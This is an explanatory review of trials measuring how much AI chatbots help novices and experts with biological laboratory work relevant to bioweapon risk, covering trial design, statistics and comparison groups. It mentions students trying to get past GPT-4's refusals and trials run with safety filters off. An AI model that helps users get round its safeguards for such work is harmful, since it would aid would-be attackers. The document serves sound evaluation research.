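Hong and colleagues had already noticed in the chat transcripts that models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues tried to find out how much these mistakes mattered.

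They focused on one early decision in the cloning task, choosing the right materials and a suitable method. This decision takes no manual skill, a wrong choice makes success impossible, and participants recorded their choices in their notebooks. A model with enough information should have been able to get it right.

In the original coding, hardly anyone failed at this point. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials and 56 of those requested the correct ones, yet only 12 completed the task. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones, so failures of hands-on work don't explain the whole drop.

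Rodriguez and colleagues recoded each person by what their notebook showed for the last attempt. Only 33 of the 60 had used the right materials, and four of those had used the wrong method, leaving 29 people whose choices could have worked. The 12 who succeeded are 21% of the original 56 but 41% of these 29.

Of the other 65 people in the AI group, 17 never requested any materials, 31 made a choice that could not have worked, and 17 chose correctly but still failed. Wrong choices therefore account for nearly half of the failures, and almost two thirds of the failures among people who requested materials.

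### How much correct advice would have changed

Rodriguez and colleagues say that the success rate for hands-on work could be "as high as 41%", because nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed later anyway. The 29 had already passed one test and may have been more careful or more able than the rest. The group is also small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 26% to 59%.

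The error could also run in the other direction. The coding uses the last attempt, so some of the 29 may have found the right choice only near the end of the eight weeks. Correct advice on the first day would have given them more time to practise.

A rough calculation suggests that wrong advice could have hidden a real benefit in this task. Suppose that all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and that 41% of them had then succeeded. The AI group would have had about 25 successes, a rate of 32% against the comparison group's 18%. The risk ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.75, and the gain of 14 points would have matched the one in cell culture. If those who chose wrongly had been only half as likely as the others to succeed with the right materials, there would have been about 18 successes and a risk ratio of 1.3. Even a 32% success rate is far below the 85.5%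 that the researchers had planned for, so wrong choices cannot explain all the failures.

The calculation assumes that better advice would have corrected every wrong choice. But some participants may have ignored good advice or left out information that the model needed. In the second case, the model gives wrong advice because the novice lacks the skill to know what to ask, so the error belongs to both categories. A model that handles vague questions better would remove the problem without teaching the novice anything.

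The counts also describe only the AI group, while uplift depends on both groups. People without AI had to make the same choice, and 14 of 76 completed the task. If about half of the people in that group who requested materials also chose wrongly, the models were about as good as a search engine for this choice. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but they used the coding that turned out to be too lenient.

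Cloning was also only one of three core tasks, and Rodriguez and colleagues picked a part of it where they expected AI to be useful. Only 14 people in the AI group, or 18%, succeeded at virus production. Even if everyone in the group had succeeded at cloning, at most those 14 could have completed all three tasks, unless the time saved had helped others with the remaining tasks. That would just have been enough for a statistically significant result, but only if all 14 had also succeeded at the third task.

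The trial's researchers do not appear to have published a reply to the reanalysis. The two teams mostly agree on the facts, and two of the four researchers who wrote the reanalysis had helped the trial team, one with the study itself and the other by commenting on the manuscript. The teams differ mainly in emphasis: Hong and colleagues stress the gap between benchmarks and practical usefulness, while Rodriguez and colleagues stress that part of this gap came from errors that models can stop making.

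### The same questions for newer models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they answer poorly written prompts much more reliably. The researchers expect more uplift in future trials with these models.

Good answers from a model have poorly predicted novices' results before. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation with a researcher who worked on the trial, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A few months later, novices with access to o3 were choosing the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts' questions make a model seem more useful to beginners than it is, because experts use the right terms and can tell when an answer is wrong.

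Testing newer models on the novices' own questions avoids the first of these problems, so it is better evidence than another benchmark score. But nobody acted on the new answers. In a real conversation, the second question depends on the first answer, and a participant who got a correct recommendation might still have misread it, doubted it or ruined the experiment later.

Newer models may also begin to supply some visual judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI designed it around the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that laboratory workers encounter. It reports that models have improved from one generation to the next but still have weaknesses. The benchmark tests agents without a human user, so it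 doesn't show whether a novice would take a usable photograph or know that something needed checking.

A trial with a third group could separate the two explanations much better than any reanalysis. Besides the AI and internet groups, it would include novices who receive correct written instructions from an expert for the same harmless tasks. If these novices did much better than the AI group, the models' advice would be holding people back, and the gap would show how much more help better models could give. If they failed about as often as the AI group, improving the written advice would not be enough.

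## Participants and real attackers

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they recruit people who resemble terrorists in some respects. The results carry over to real attackers only if those respects determine how much AI helps. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities and give preliminary guidance on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. They write that AI's effect could depend on many characteristics of the user, and that researchers don't yet fully understand which.

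A characteristic that changes the size of the effect is called a *moderator*. Participants can differ from attackers in other ways without weakening the premise. For example, if attackers are older than students, the age difference matters only if AI helps older and younger people by different amounts.

### Who takes part

Hong and colleagues, who ran the eight-week laboratory trial, advertised for participants at Boston universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants had to be free for four hours a day, five days a week, from late June to late August, which suits students on summer break. The average age was about 24. At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a test of nonverbal reasoning and scored about 115 on average, higher than roughly five in six people in the general population.

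In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos team expects most laboratory trials to use college students, and assumes these students will already be motivated and know something about AI. Other organisations use their own employees, or only people with a security clearance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that staff at AI companies may be more technically able than many threat actors, and that people with clearances may know much more about the subject. Participants who work together might also help one another, which would spoil a measurement of what each person can do alone.

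*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights of written plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The study set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. For the biological plans, they needed at least one college course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in one. These limits make it clear whom the results describe, but they also restrict the main finding, that AI materially improved only the radiological plans, to people with a little training.

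Each participant in that study received a fictional attacker's life story, including how the attacker became radicalised, and planned from the attacker's point of view. Role-playing may affect what participants write in a plan, but it can't make them willing to spend a year on the project or afraid of the police.

### Who has attempted biological attacks

Few people have attempted biological attacks, and the best-known cases involved people with relevant training. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people in Oregon ill with salmonella, and a nurse helped lead the attack. People with postgraduate training in science led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before prosecutors could charge him.

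None of these attackers was a lone beginner, but the record probably overrepresents skilled people. An untrained person who wanted to grow a pathogen in 1995 most likely gave up early and left no trace. These attacks predate chatbots, so they show who could make progress without AI. Novice trials test whether AI adds new people to that group.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, treats four kinds of threat actor separately. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still lack expertise and practical skill. Organised groups can do more with the same information because their members pool skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can get round checks that would stop an outsider. States gain relatively little because they are already highly capable, though even a small improvement could matter a great deal in a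 programme with specialist staff and advanced equipment. So far these assessments are mostly judgements rather than measurements, since very few trials compare different kinds of user. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users.

### Persistence, money, teamwork and fear

McCaslin and colleagues note that threat models often involve highly motivated and persistent people, and advise researchers to pay participants a fair hourly rate plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Their participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, so they were fairly committed. But they could not study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

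As people make more attempts at a task, the uplift from AI can grow and then shrink. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 5% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it, and that attempts are independent. After one attempt, the gain is 5 percentage points. After 20 attempts, 64% of people without AI have succeeded at least once, compared with 88% of those with it, so the gain is 24 points. After 100 attempts, nearly everyone has succeeded either way, and the gain is less than one point. The risk ratio falls throughout, from 2 to 1.4 to almost exactly 1. An attacker who tries somewhat harder than the participants might therefore gain more from AI than they did, but for one who never gives up, AI might only save time.

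However, real attempts are not independent. Someone who has misunderstood a procedure may repeat the same mistake 20 times. A chatbot that can point out the mistake would help a persistent person more than someone who would have quit anyway.

The Los Alamos team suggests a rule of thumb for the size of trials: the AI group should have about as many people as one divided by the probability that a threat actor would stop using the AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is 5%, the group needs 20 people. An attacker who always failed would make 20 attempts on average before stopping, so the trial would contain about as many attempts as one attacker makes. The rule treats 20 people trying once as equivalent to one person trying 20 times, even though 20 people have different abilities, while one person keeps the same weaknesses and learns from earlier failures. The rule also doesn't indicate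 how precisely a trial of that size would estimate uplift.

An attacker's money could raise or lower uplift. A rich attacker can hire a specialist or pay for training, which leaves less for a chatbot to add, while a poor one may be unable to act on a chatbot's advice at all. Participants in the laboratory trial had free use of a well-stocked laboratory but could not pay anyone for help, a combination that few attackers would have.

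A team with an experienced biologist has less need of a chatbot's explanations, but the biologist can also catch chatbot errors that the novices often missed. There is little evidence on which effect is larger. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND study that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a 2023 language model. The study found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, but with so few teams it could have detected only a very large one. No wet-lab trial with teams appears to have been published.

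Fear of being caught probably matters most because it limits an attacker's alternatives to AI. A student with a failed experiment can ask a professor, but an attacker may not dare to ask anyone, which makes a chatbot more useful. Hong and colleagues partly reproduced this situation by blocking email and messaging and letting participants read forums but not post on them. But an attacker may also be afraid to describe the problem to a chatbot whose operator could read the conversation, a worry participants did not have. In Gupta and colleagues' study, experts estimated how likely security forces would be to stop each plan, but the people writing the plans ran no risk.

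### OpenAI's comparison of experts and students

Researchers have discussed skill more than any other difference between trial participants and real attackers, and OpenAI tried early on to measure its influence. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a study of GPT-4, then the company's best model, with 50 biologists and 50 students. The biologists had doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and the students had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about stages of making a biological threat, and experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

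On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' scores by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. It raised the students' scores by 0.25 points for accuracy and 0.41 for completeness. None of these gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most.

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, which they used under supervision at a secure site. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The experts' larger gain could therefore come from their expertise, from using a model that refused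 less often, or from chance, which is a serious possibility with only about 25 people in each condition.

The students were not typical beginners either. Their median age was 25, and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, so the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. About half of the students used language models every day, while very few of the experts did. Every participant had also passed a criminal background check, which was a sensible precaution but separates them from the people of concern, perhaps more directly than any other trait.

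The study gives some reason to worry about both experts and beginners. Experts gained more from GPT-4 on average, but students who used it scored about as well as unassisted experts on two of the five questions. The study is too small to show which group is the greater concern, and it tested a model that is now more than three years old.

### Whether novices or experts matter more

The main argument for concentrating on novices is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one adult in a million would kill thousands of people if they could. A country with 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 are trained biologists, would have about 100 such people, with only about a 10% chance that any of them is a trained biologist. If a model enabled even a few of the untrained people, it would add more dangerous individuals than the country had before. Experts also need less help, and they have careers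 to lose and colleagues who might notice something.

The argument for concentrating on experts is that they can benefit from weaker models than novices can. They know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and can carry out the advice. A model may have to be very good before a beginner can finish a difficult project with it, while a somewhat weaker model may be enough to solve the one problem holding up a specialist. A developer that waits for novices to succeed in a trial would then recognise the risk from experts late. An expert's attempt could also do more damage than a novice's.

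Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, built a simple mathematical model of who is most likely to carry out a successful attack. In the model, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them. A successful attack most likely comes from a powerful actor if it requires many steps, and from one of the many weak actors if it requires few.

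Differences in the chance of passing each step multiply over a whole task. Suppose 100 weak actors each have a 50% chance of passing any step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. With ten steps, each weak actor has about a one in a thousand chance of success, so all 100 together can expect about 0.10 successes, compared with 0.35 for the strong actor. With three steps, the weak actors can expect 12.5 successes and the strong actor 0.73.

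Now suppose AI raises the chance of passing each of the ten steps to 60% for weak actors and 95% for the strong one. Expected successes rise from 0.10 to 0.60 for the weak actors and from 0.35 to 0.60 for the strong one. The strong actor posed more risk before, but AI adds about twice as much risk through the weak ones. Other invented numbers could easily reverse this result. The example shows only that Sandberg and Nelson's result about who poses the most risk does not settle who should be in an uplift trial, because AI may increase the risk from other actors more.

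Expert trials are better for early warning, while novice trials are better for judging whether the number of capable people is about to grow sharply. People whose skills fall between those of novices and experts may deserve more attention than either group. Someone with a biology degree has usually learned the basic manual techniques but may not be able to diagnose an unusual failure. Jia and colleagues estimate that such diagnosis takes years to learn, and models already score higher than specialists on troubleshooting questions. Biology graduates also far outnumber virologists.

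No published trial appears to have measured uplift among experienced biologists, or even recent graduates, in a wet lab. Anthropic has reported gains for biologists with doctorates, but on written plans. A wet-lab trial would be expensive, and experts vary more than beginners do. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience may have little in common with a professor who has 20. Researchers could reduce the effect of this variation by having each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. They would also need tasks that experts often fail, because a model can't do much to raise a success rate that is already close to 100%.

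### Applying a result to people with a different baseline

Without trials of experts, researchers can only extrapolate from novices. Even if AI helps both groups equally, the prediction for experts depends on what "equally" means.

Suppose a trial finds that AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. Suppose also that people with more training succeed 40% of the time without AI. Each row of the table is based on the assumption that one measure of the effect is the same for both groups.

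| Measure assumed to be the same | Effect in novices | Predicted success rate with AI, from a 40% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 5 points | 45% |
| Odds ratio | 2.1 | 58% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 80% |

All three predictions fit the novice trial perfectly, but one suggests that trained people would gain almost nothing, and another that most of their failures would disappear. The risk ratio can't be the same for every group, because doubling a 60% success rate would give 120%. The odds ratio never produces an impossible prediction, but that isn't evidence that it is the right measure.

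Extrapolating from experts to novices is no safer. Suppose AI raised experts' success rate from 40% to 60%. Novices with a 5% baseline would then reach 25% if the risk difference were the same for them, about 11% if the odds ratio were the same, and 7.5% if the risk ratio were the same.

Which measure to use depends on how AI helps, and more participants from the same group would not show that. Suppose half of all novices fail because they choose the wrong materials, but would otherwise succeed as often as the rest. If AI corrects every such mistake, the novices' success rate doubles. The rate would also double among trained people if half of them made the same mistake, but they probably make it less often, so the novices' risk ratio would overstate their gain. If AI mainly helps with a late step that few novices ever reach, trained people would gain more than the novice trial suggests.

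Detailed records of where people fail are more useful for extrapolation than the overall success rate. For example, wrong choices of materials and methods held back many novices in molecular cloning, so someone predicting the effect on biology graduates could start by finding out how often graduates make the same mistakes.

### Hong and colleagues' search for moderators

Researchers can also look within a trial for participant characteristics that moderate uplift. For example, if AI helped the more experienced novices much more than the less experienced ones, that would be a clue about its effect on experts. If researchers knew how uplift varied with each characteristic, they could reweight a trial's results to estimate uplift in another population.

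Hong and colleagues looked for such patterns in cell culture, the only later task with enough successes. They tested whether the odds ratio for AI changed with four participant characteristics. In the table, 1 means no change, while 0.5 would mean that the odds ratio halves for each standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) that a participant is above average.

| Characteristic | Change in AI's odds ratio per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
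|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.94 | 0.39 to 2.27 | 0.90 |
| Experience in biology | 0.68 | 0.34 to 1.36 | 0.27 |
| Experience with AI | 0.57 | 0.28 to 1.16 | 0.12 |
| YouTube searches | 0.66 | 0.27 to 1.65 | 0.38 |

None of the results is significant, and Hong and colleagues conclude that they found no subgroup with a substantially different effect. However, the estimates are not small. Across all participants, the odds ratio for AI in cell culture was about 1.8. If the estimate for experience with AI were exactly right, the odds ratio would be about 3 for someone with one standard deviation less experience than average and about 1, meaning no benefit, for someone with one standard deviation more. That would be surprising, since most people expect those with more chatbot practice to benefit more. The confidence interval also includes a slight increase in benefit with experience,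 so there are too few data to tell whether experience raises or lowers the benefit.

Testing for a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an effect, takes many more people than testing for the effect itself. If a trial is split into equal halves, each half's effect is estimated from half as many people, and the difference between the two estimates has the uncertainty of both. Its standard error is about twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes about four times as many people.

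For cell culture, the standard error of the overall difference was about 8 percentage points, so it would be about 16 for a comparison between two halves of the participants. The benefit of AI would have to differ by roughly 44 points between the halves to give an 80% chance of a significant result. Given the average gain of 14 points, AI would have had to add 36 points in one half and subtract 8 in the other. Hong and colleagues' tests used the full range of each characteristic, which gives somewhat more statistical power, but not enough to change the conclusion.

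Another problem is that Hong and colleagues admitted only people with almost no laboratory experience. Of these participants, 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. The average score was just under 5, with a standard deviation of about the same size. A score of 25 would be more than four standard deviations above the average, far outside the range the trial could examine. Even a much larger trial with these entry rules could compare only complete novices with people who had slightly more experience.

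A participant characteristic can predict success without moderating the effect of AI, and nonverbal reasoning seems to be an example. In cell culture, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on it had almost twice the odds of success, both with AI (odds ratio 1.84) and without it (1.95), so there is no sign that better reasoners gained more from the model. Even if AI multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, their gains in percentage points would differ. Multiplying the odds by 1.8 raises a 30% chance of success to about 44%, but a 90% chance only to about 94%.

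The YouTube result is harder to interpret than the others because the searches took place during the trial. Access to AI may have changed how often people searched, and if it did, random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison between people who searched equally often. The four characteristics also leave out motive, money and willingness to break the law, which a trial with volunteers has little chance of examining.

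### Averages and rare individuals

Moderators also matter because a trial normally reports an average, while an attack may need only one unusually capable person.

Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack. Ten are talented enough that AI raises their chance of success from 5% to 25%. The other 990 have no chance with or without it. AI then raises the expected number of successes from 0.5 to 2.5, but the average success rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.25%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points that hardly anyone would call material.

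A trial of 150 people from this population would almost certainly miss the effect. On average it would include one or two of the talented people, and about four out of five such trials would have no successes in either group. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 6,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably.

If researchers could identify the talented people beforehand, a trial with 50 of them per group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect. So selecting the right participants could matter far more than recruiting many. But it is hard to know what to select for. McCaslin and colleagues pass on advice to record participants' education, experience with AI and cognitive or behavioural traits, which could at least help researchers form a hypothesis for the next trial.

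Nine novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed all three core tasks, and five of them had no AI, so some exceptional novices can complete them without a chatbot. We cannot tell whether any of the other four would have failed without one.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a more extreme case. Before releasing the AI model Beam, its developer gave people without a scientific education either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a virus. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score.

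The developer acknowledges the small sample and the outlier, but concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The results do not justify that conclusion, because the trial had no group without AI and so could not measure the uplift from either model. The participant who scored 56 may have done well with only a search engine, or may have scored very low without the model's help.

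## The AI access and the comparison group

An attacker with the same abilities as the participants might still get more out of a model than the AI group did, or have better alternatives to it than the comparison group had.

### How the novices used their models

Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's laboratory trial, writes for METR that such trials measure a model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it. Getting the best out of a model, which researchers call *elicitation*, includes writing better prompts, training users and adding software tools.

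Everyone in the trial took a four-hour course in using AI before random assignment. The course covered writing prompts, uploading documents and images, and dealing with made-up answers, but used no examples from the laboratory tasks. Because both groups took it, the trial cannot show how much the course added.

The AI group then sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than they used any single website. Some people hardly used the models over the eight weeks, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's input and output.

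Hong and colleagues found no clear link between AI use and success in cell culture, and they take this as evidence against the simple idea that more use brings better results. The odds ratio was 1.39 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) for the number of tokens per session and 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) for images, which 40% of the group never uploaded.

These intervals are wide, and participants decided for themselves how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help than someone whose cells are thriving. Heavy use could therefore improve participants' results while also being more common among those who were struggling, and the two effects could cancel out.

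In the written tests, Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but if a model is usually better than the person checking it, some of those checks will replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the laboratory, where models often gave wrong advice, more deference could have made results worse. A skilled user therefore needs to know when to trust a model, which four hours of general training can hardly teach.

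An attacker could practise for months, and Righetti adds that other developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Researchers could test the effect of practice by randomly assigning half of the AI group to a much longer course.

### Safeguards and open weights

The models in the laboratory trial ran with their safety filters switched off. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on, but most participants showed no sign of being hindered by them.

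A trial with safeguards disabled estimates how much the model could help if they failed. Leaving them on gives a result closer to the help users get from the public product, but only if the tasks would trigger the safeguards. Researchers usually choose harmless tasks, and a filter that allows a question about a harmless procedure might still block the same question about a dangerous one.

Suppose a model with safeguards off raises the success rate from 10% to 22%. If safeguards stop three quarters of attackers from getting any useful help, the average uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 3. This assumes the remaining quarter still gain 12 points on average. If they are unusually good at using the model's help, they gain more than that, and the average uplift across all attackers is higher than 3 points.

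For some models, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run and modify a copy, and the developer can't recall the copies or add safeguards to them. A trial with safeguards off is more relevant to such a model than one with safeguards on, although its results apply only to the version the researchers tested.

### Agents that do some of the work

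In the laboratory trial, a novice had to think of each question, judge the answer and act on it. An AI agent can take over some of these steps.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested agents built on seven leading models. Many scored around 80% when asked to name software for a given function, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. Most agents could run the study's two programs, but not every time. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working unsupervised.

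The researchers also varied how much biological detail they put in the prompts, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably help. If that holds more widely, expertise may make less difference to someone who hands a task to an agent than to someone who asks a chatbot for advice. But two programs are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and the study did not measure uplift because it had no human users. The companies' safeguards also blocked many requests, so it is harder to tell what some of the models could do.

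Agents can also direct physical work if they have access to an automated laboratory. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The project cut the cost of making a fluorescent protein by 40% compared with the previous best result.

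Ginkgo's staff and OpenAI chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and the robots carried them out. The biggest improvement came after the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data analysis tools. The team improved its biological materials at the same time, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

Experts ran this project in an expensive facility, so it is poor evidence about novices. But it does show that the person using a model doesn't have to do the pipetting, whereas participants in the laboratory trial did their own.

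### Models that change during and after a trial

Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. The AI group got two new models, GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The comparison between the groups was still fair, but the trial estimated the effect of a changing collection of models rather than of any one model.

Developers can also change a model without announcing it. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised account of the 16 interviews, quotes a researcher who was preparing a cybersecurity study when the same model began to refuse more requests. The team could no longer get the earlier version. In a three-month study, participants who started late could be using a noticeably different product from those who started early.

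Results also become outdated quickly. Hong and colleagues published their trial's results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November, OpenAI was using its laboratory benchmark to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which existed during the trial.

Righetti's main proposal is to run large trials about twice a year, separately from any particular model's release. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial. They could keep using benchmarks for each release, and the trials would show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do.

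Even on this schedule, if each trial took six months to publish, as this one did, the latest results would always be six months to a year old. For periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear.

He thinks the main obstacle is finding enough good staff, not money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year. Trials of other threats, such as expert teams working on new weapons, would be even harder, and he wants researchers to start piloting them now.

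Righetti warns against relying on trials alone, because nobody yet knows whether they overstate or understate real-world effects. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, since that work takes months. His schedule assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is possible if the model runs on the developer's own computers but not if its weights have been published.

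### What "internet only" left out

The comparison group in the laboratory trial could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The researchers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, as well as contact with other people. Zhang and colleagues likewise told their comparison group to avoid Google's AI summaries.

The "internet only" group therefore had an internet with hardly any AI and could not ask anyone for help. The AI group could not ask people either, but the ban can still distort the comparison, because a forum and a chatbot can provide the same help, and a chatbot adds more for people who have no forum. The success rates in this table are invented.

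| Can participants post on forums? | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Yes | 16% | 21% | 5 points |

A trial that banned posting would measure an uplift of 10 points, which is accurate for people who can't ask anyone but double the true uplift for people who can. Banning contact with other people could also make AI look less useful than it is, if those people would have helped participants spot a chatbot's mistakes.

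Banning human help may be reasonable in a trial that models an attacker who is afraid of being discovered if they ask questions. That fear is a weaker reason to remove AI summaries, because ordinary searches show them automatically. Removing them makes sense if the researchers want to measure what AI as a whole contributes, but the result will overstate what a chatbot adds to an ordinary search engine.

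### Covert use of AI

If members of the comparison group secretly use AI, the trial will understate uplift. A simple formula gives the size of the error, provided that access affects results only through use and that everyone who uses the model gains equally:

*measured uplift = true uplift × (share of the AI group using the model − share of the comparison group using it)*

Suppose the true uplift is 10 points, and 90% of the AI group and 20% of the comparison group use the model. The trial will then measure an uplift of about 7 points. Dividing that result by the difference between the two shares, 0.7, recovers the true figure, but researchers can only do this if they know how many people in the comparison group cheated.

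In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to using AI, in at most a quarter of their sessions. If nobody else used it, AI was used in no more than about 1.3% of the group's sessions. Leaving these four people out did not change any of the conclusions. More people may have used it, because people don't always admit to breaking rules, and the researchers could control the study's laptops more easily than what participants did at home.

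Even fairly widespread cheating would not have changed the results much. If a fifth of the comparison group had used AI as fully as the AI group did, the true gain in cell culture would be 17 points rather than the measured 13.6. For all three core tasks together, the upper end of the confidence interval would rise from 6.9 points to about 8.6. Such cheating would make a real advantage look smaller, but it would not explain why slightly fewer people in the AI group completed all three tasks.

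Zhang and colleagues point out that there is no placebo for a chatbot, so participants also know which group they are in. As in the written tests, people without AI may give up sooner, which would inflate the measured uplift even if the marking is blind.

### One new model, three uplifts

As AI becomes part of everyday software, comparing people with and without it gets harder. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial with 193 teachers at private schools in Turkey. The researchers randomly gave some of them a specially adapted AI assistant, but the others were free to use any other AI tool. Average exam results did not change. AI may have made no difference to the results, or many teachers in both groups may have been using it.

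This was still a reasonable comparison for a school deciding whether to buy that assistant for teachers who already use AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said "it's always relative to something" when discussing the comparison group's technology.

For a new model, the comparison group could have no AI, last year's model, or the best model anyone can get for free. Suppose people with the new model succeed 25% of the time. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of people a trial would then need in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result.

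| Comparison group has | Success rate | Uplift from the new model | Risk ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 15 points | 2.5 | 100 |
| Last year's model | 18% | 7 points | 1.4 | 540 |
| Best free model | 22% | 3 points | 1.1 | 3,100 |

A developer could truthfully report any of the three uplifts. A trial with 100 people per group would probably find a significant effect compared with no AI, but very probably none compared with the best free model. "No significant uplift" could therefore mean only that the comparison group had a good chatbot.

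The comparison with no AI shows how much AI has changed what people can do, which matters to a government deciding how much to spend on other defences. The comparison with last year's model shows how fast the danger is growing. The best free model is the natural comparison for deciding whether to release a new model, because an attacker who can't get the new model could use the free one instead.

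But small uplifts can add up if developers decide on each release by comparing the new model only with free ones. Suppose the success rate starts at 10%, each new model adds 3 percentage points, and free models catch up before the next release. After five releases, the success rate is 25%. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Two developers about to release equally good models could also each use the other's model as the comparison, and both would find no uplift.

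The best free model can also be a misleading comparison if attackers don't know about it or can't run it. And a company can withdraw a free model that runs on its own computers, so its availability is partly a policy choice.

People who have relied on chatbots for years may become worse at searching without them, which would lower the scores of a control group with no AI. A trial in 2030 could then find more uplift than one in 2025 even if both tested the same model.

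The safest design would put all these groups in the same trial. Participants and tasks usually differ between trials, so researchers can't simply subtract one trial's result from another's. But the table shows how expensive the smaller comparisons would be, so most researchers will have to choose which groups to include. Readers can't easily interpret a report of "uplift" or "no uplift" unless they know what the comparison group could use.

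### Problems and remedies from the interviews

Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 people and interviewed 16, only one of whom worked at an AI company. They grouped the difficulties that came up into nine problems. The table lists each problem with remedies that interviewees used or proposed.

| Problem | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Tasks cover only part of the real project | Share tasks between organisations; ask experts beforehand how well the tasks represent it; score separate steps |
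| It is unclear what the comparison group should have | Say which tools AI would replace; agree on standard sets of tools |
| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Study products that companies release to some users before others |
| Participants differ in skill with AI | Measure skill, randomise within skill levels, or train everyone |
| The model changes during the study | Get a fixed, labelled version from the developer |
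| The comparison group uses AI, or the groups share what they learn | Lend restricted laptops, keep the groups apart, monitor use, let people confess afterwards without penalty |
| Participants know whether they have AI | Keep assessors and analysts from knowing |
| Reports omit how researchers ran the study | Give fuller reports to readers with permission to see sensitive details |
| Results go out of date | State the model, date and comparison clearly; combine trials with forecasts |

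Paskov and colleagues judge that most of these problems have precedents in other kinds of trial. The exception is a model that changes during a study. Researchers can't solve that problem alone, because only the developer can guarantee a fixed version of a closed model.

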